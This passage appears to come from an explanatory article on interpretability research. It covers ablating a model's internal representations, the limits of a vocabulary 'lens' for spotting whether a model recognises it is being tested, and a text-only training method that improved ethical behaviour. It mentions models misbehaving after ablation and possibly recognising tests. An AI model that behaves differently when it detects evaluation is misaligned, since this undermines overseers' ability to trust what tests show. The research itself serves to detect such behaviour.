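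However, removing a representation also interferes with the model, much as pushing models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, so some of the bad behaviour might come from the damage. Researchers can check this by removing unrelated concepts to the same extent and seeing whether the model behaves as badly. Showing that the model misbehaves in a realistic situation without any interference would also help, though if the behaviour is dangerous, that may be what they are trying to avoid.

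The lens is also incomplete. It only finds concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it misses many that take several words to express, and its results for about the first third of the layers are mostly unintelligible. The model may therefore have recognised a test even if "test" doesn't appear in the lens's output.

The researchers also used what they had learned to design a new kind of training. If a model reasons silently with the same representations it would use to speak, teaching it what to say about a situation might change how it reasons in that situation. They trained a model to explain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained it on that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" had become more prominent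 in the lens, and removing their representations undid most of the improvement.

The training uses only text, so a developer could apply it without looking inside a model. But the idea came from a theory about the model's internals. Without that theory, there would have been little reason to expect that training a model on answers to a question nobody asks would change its behaviour.
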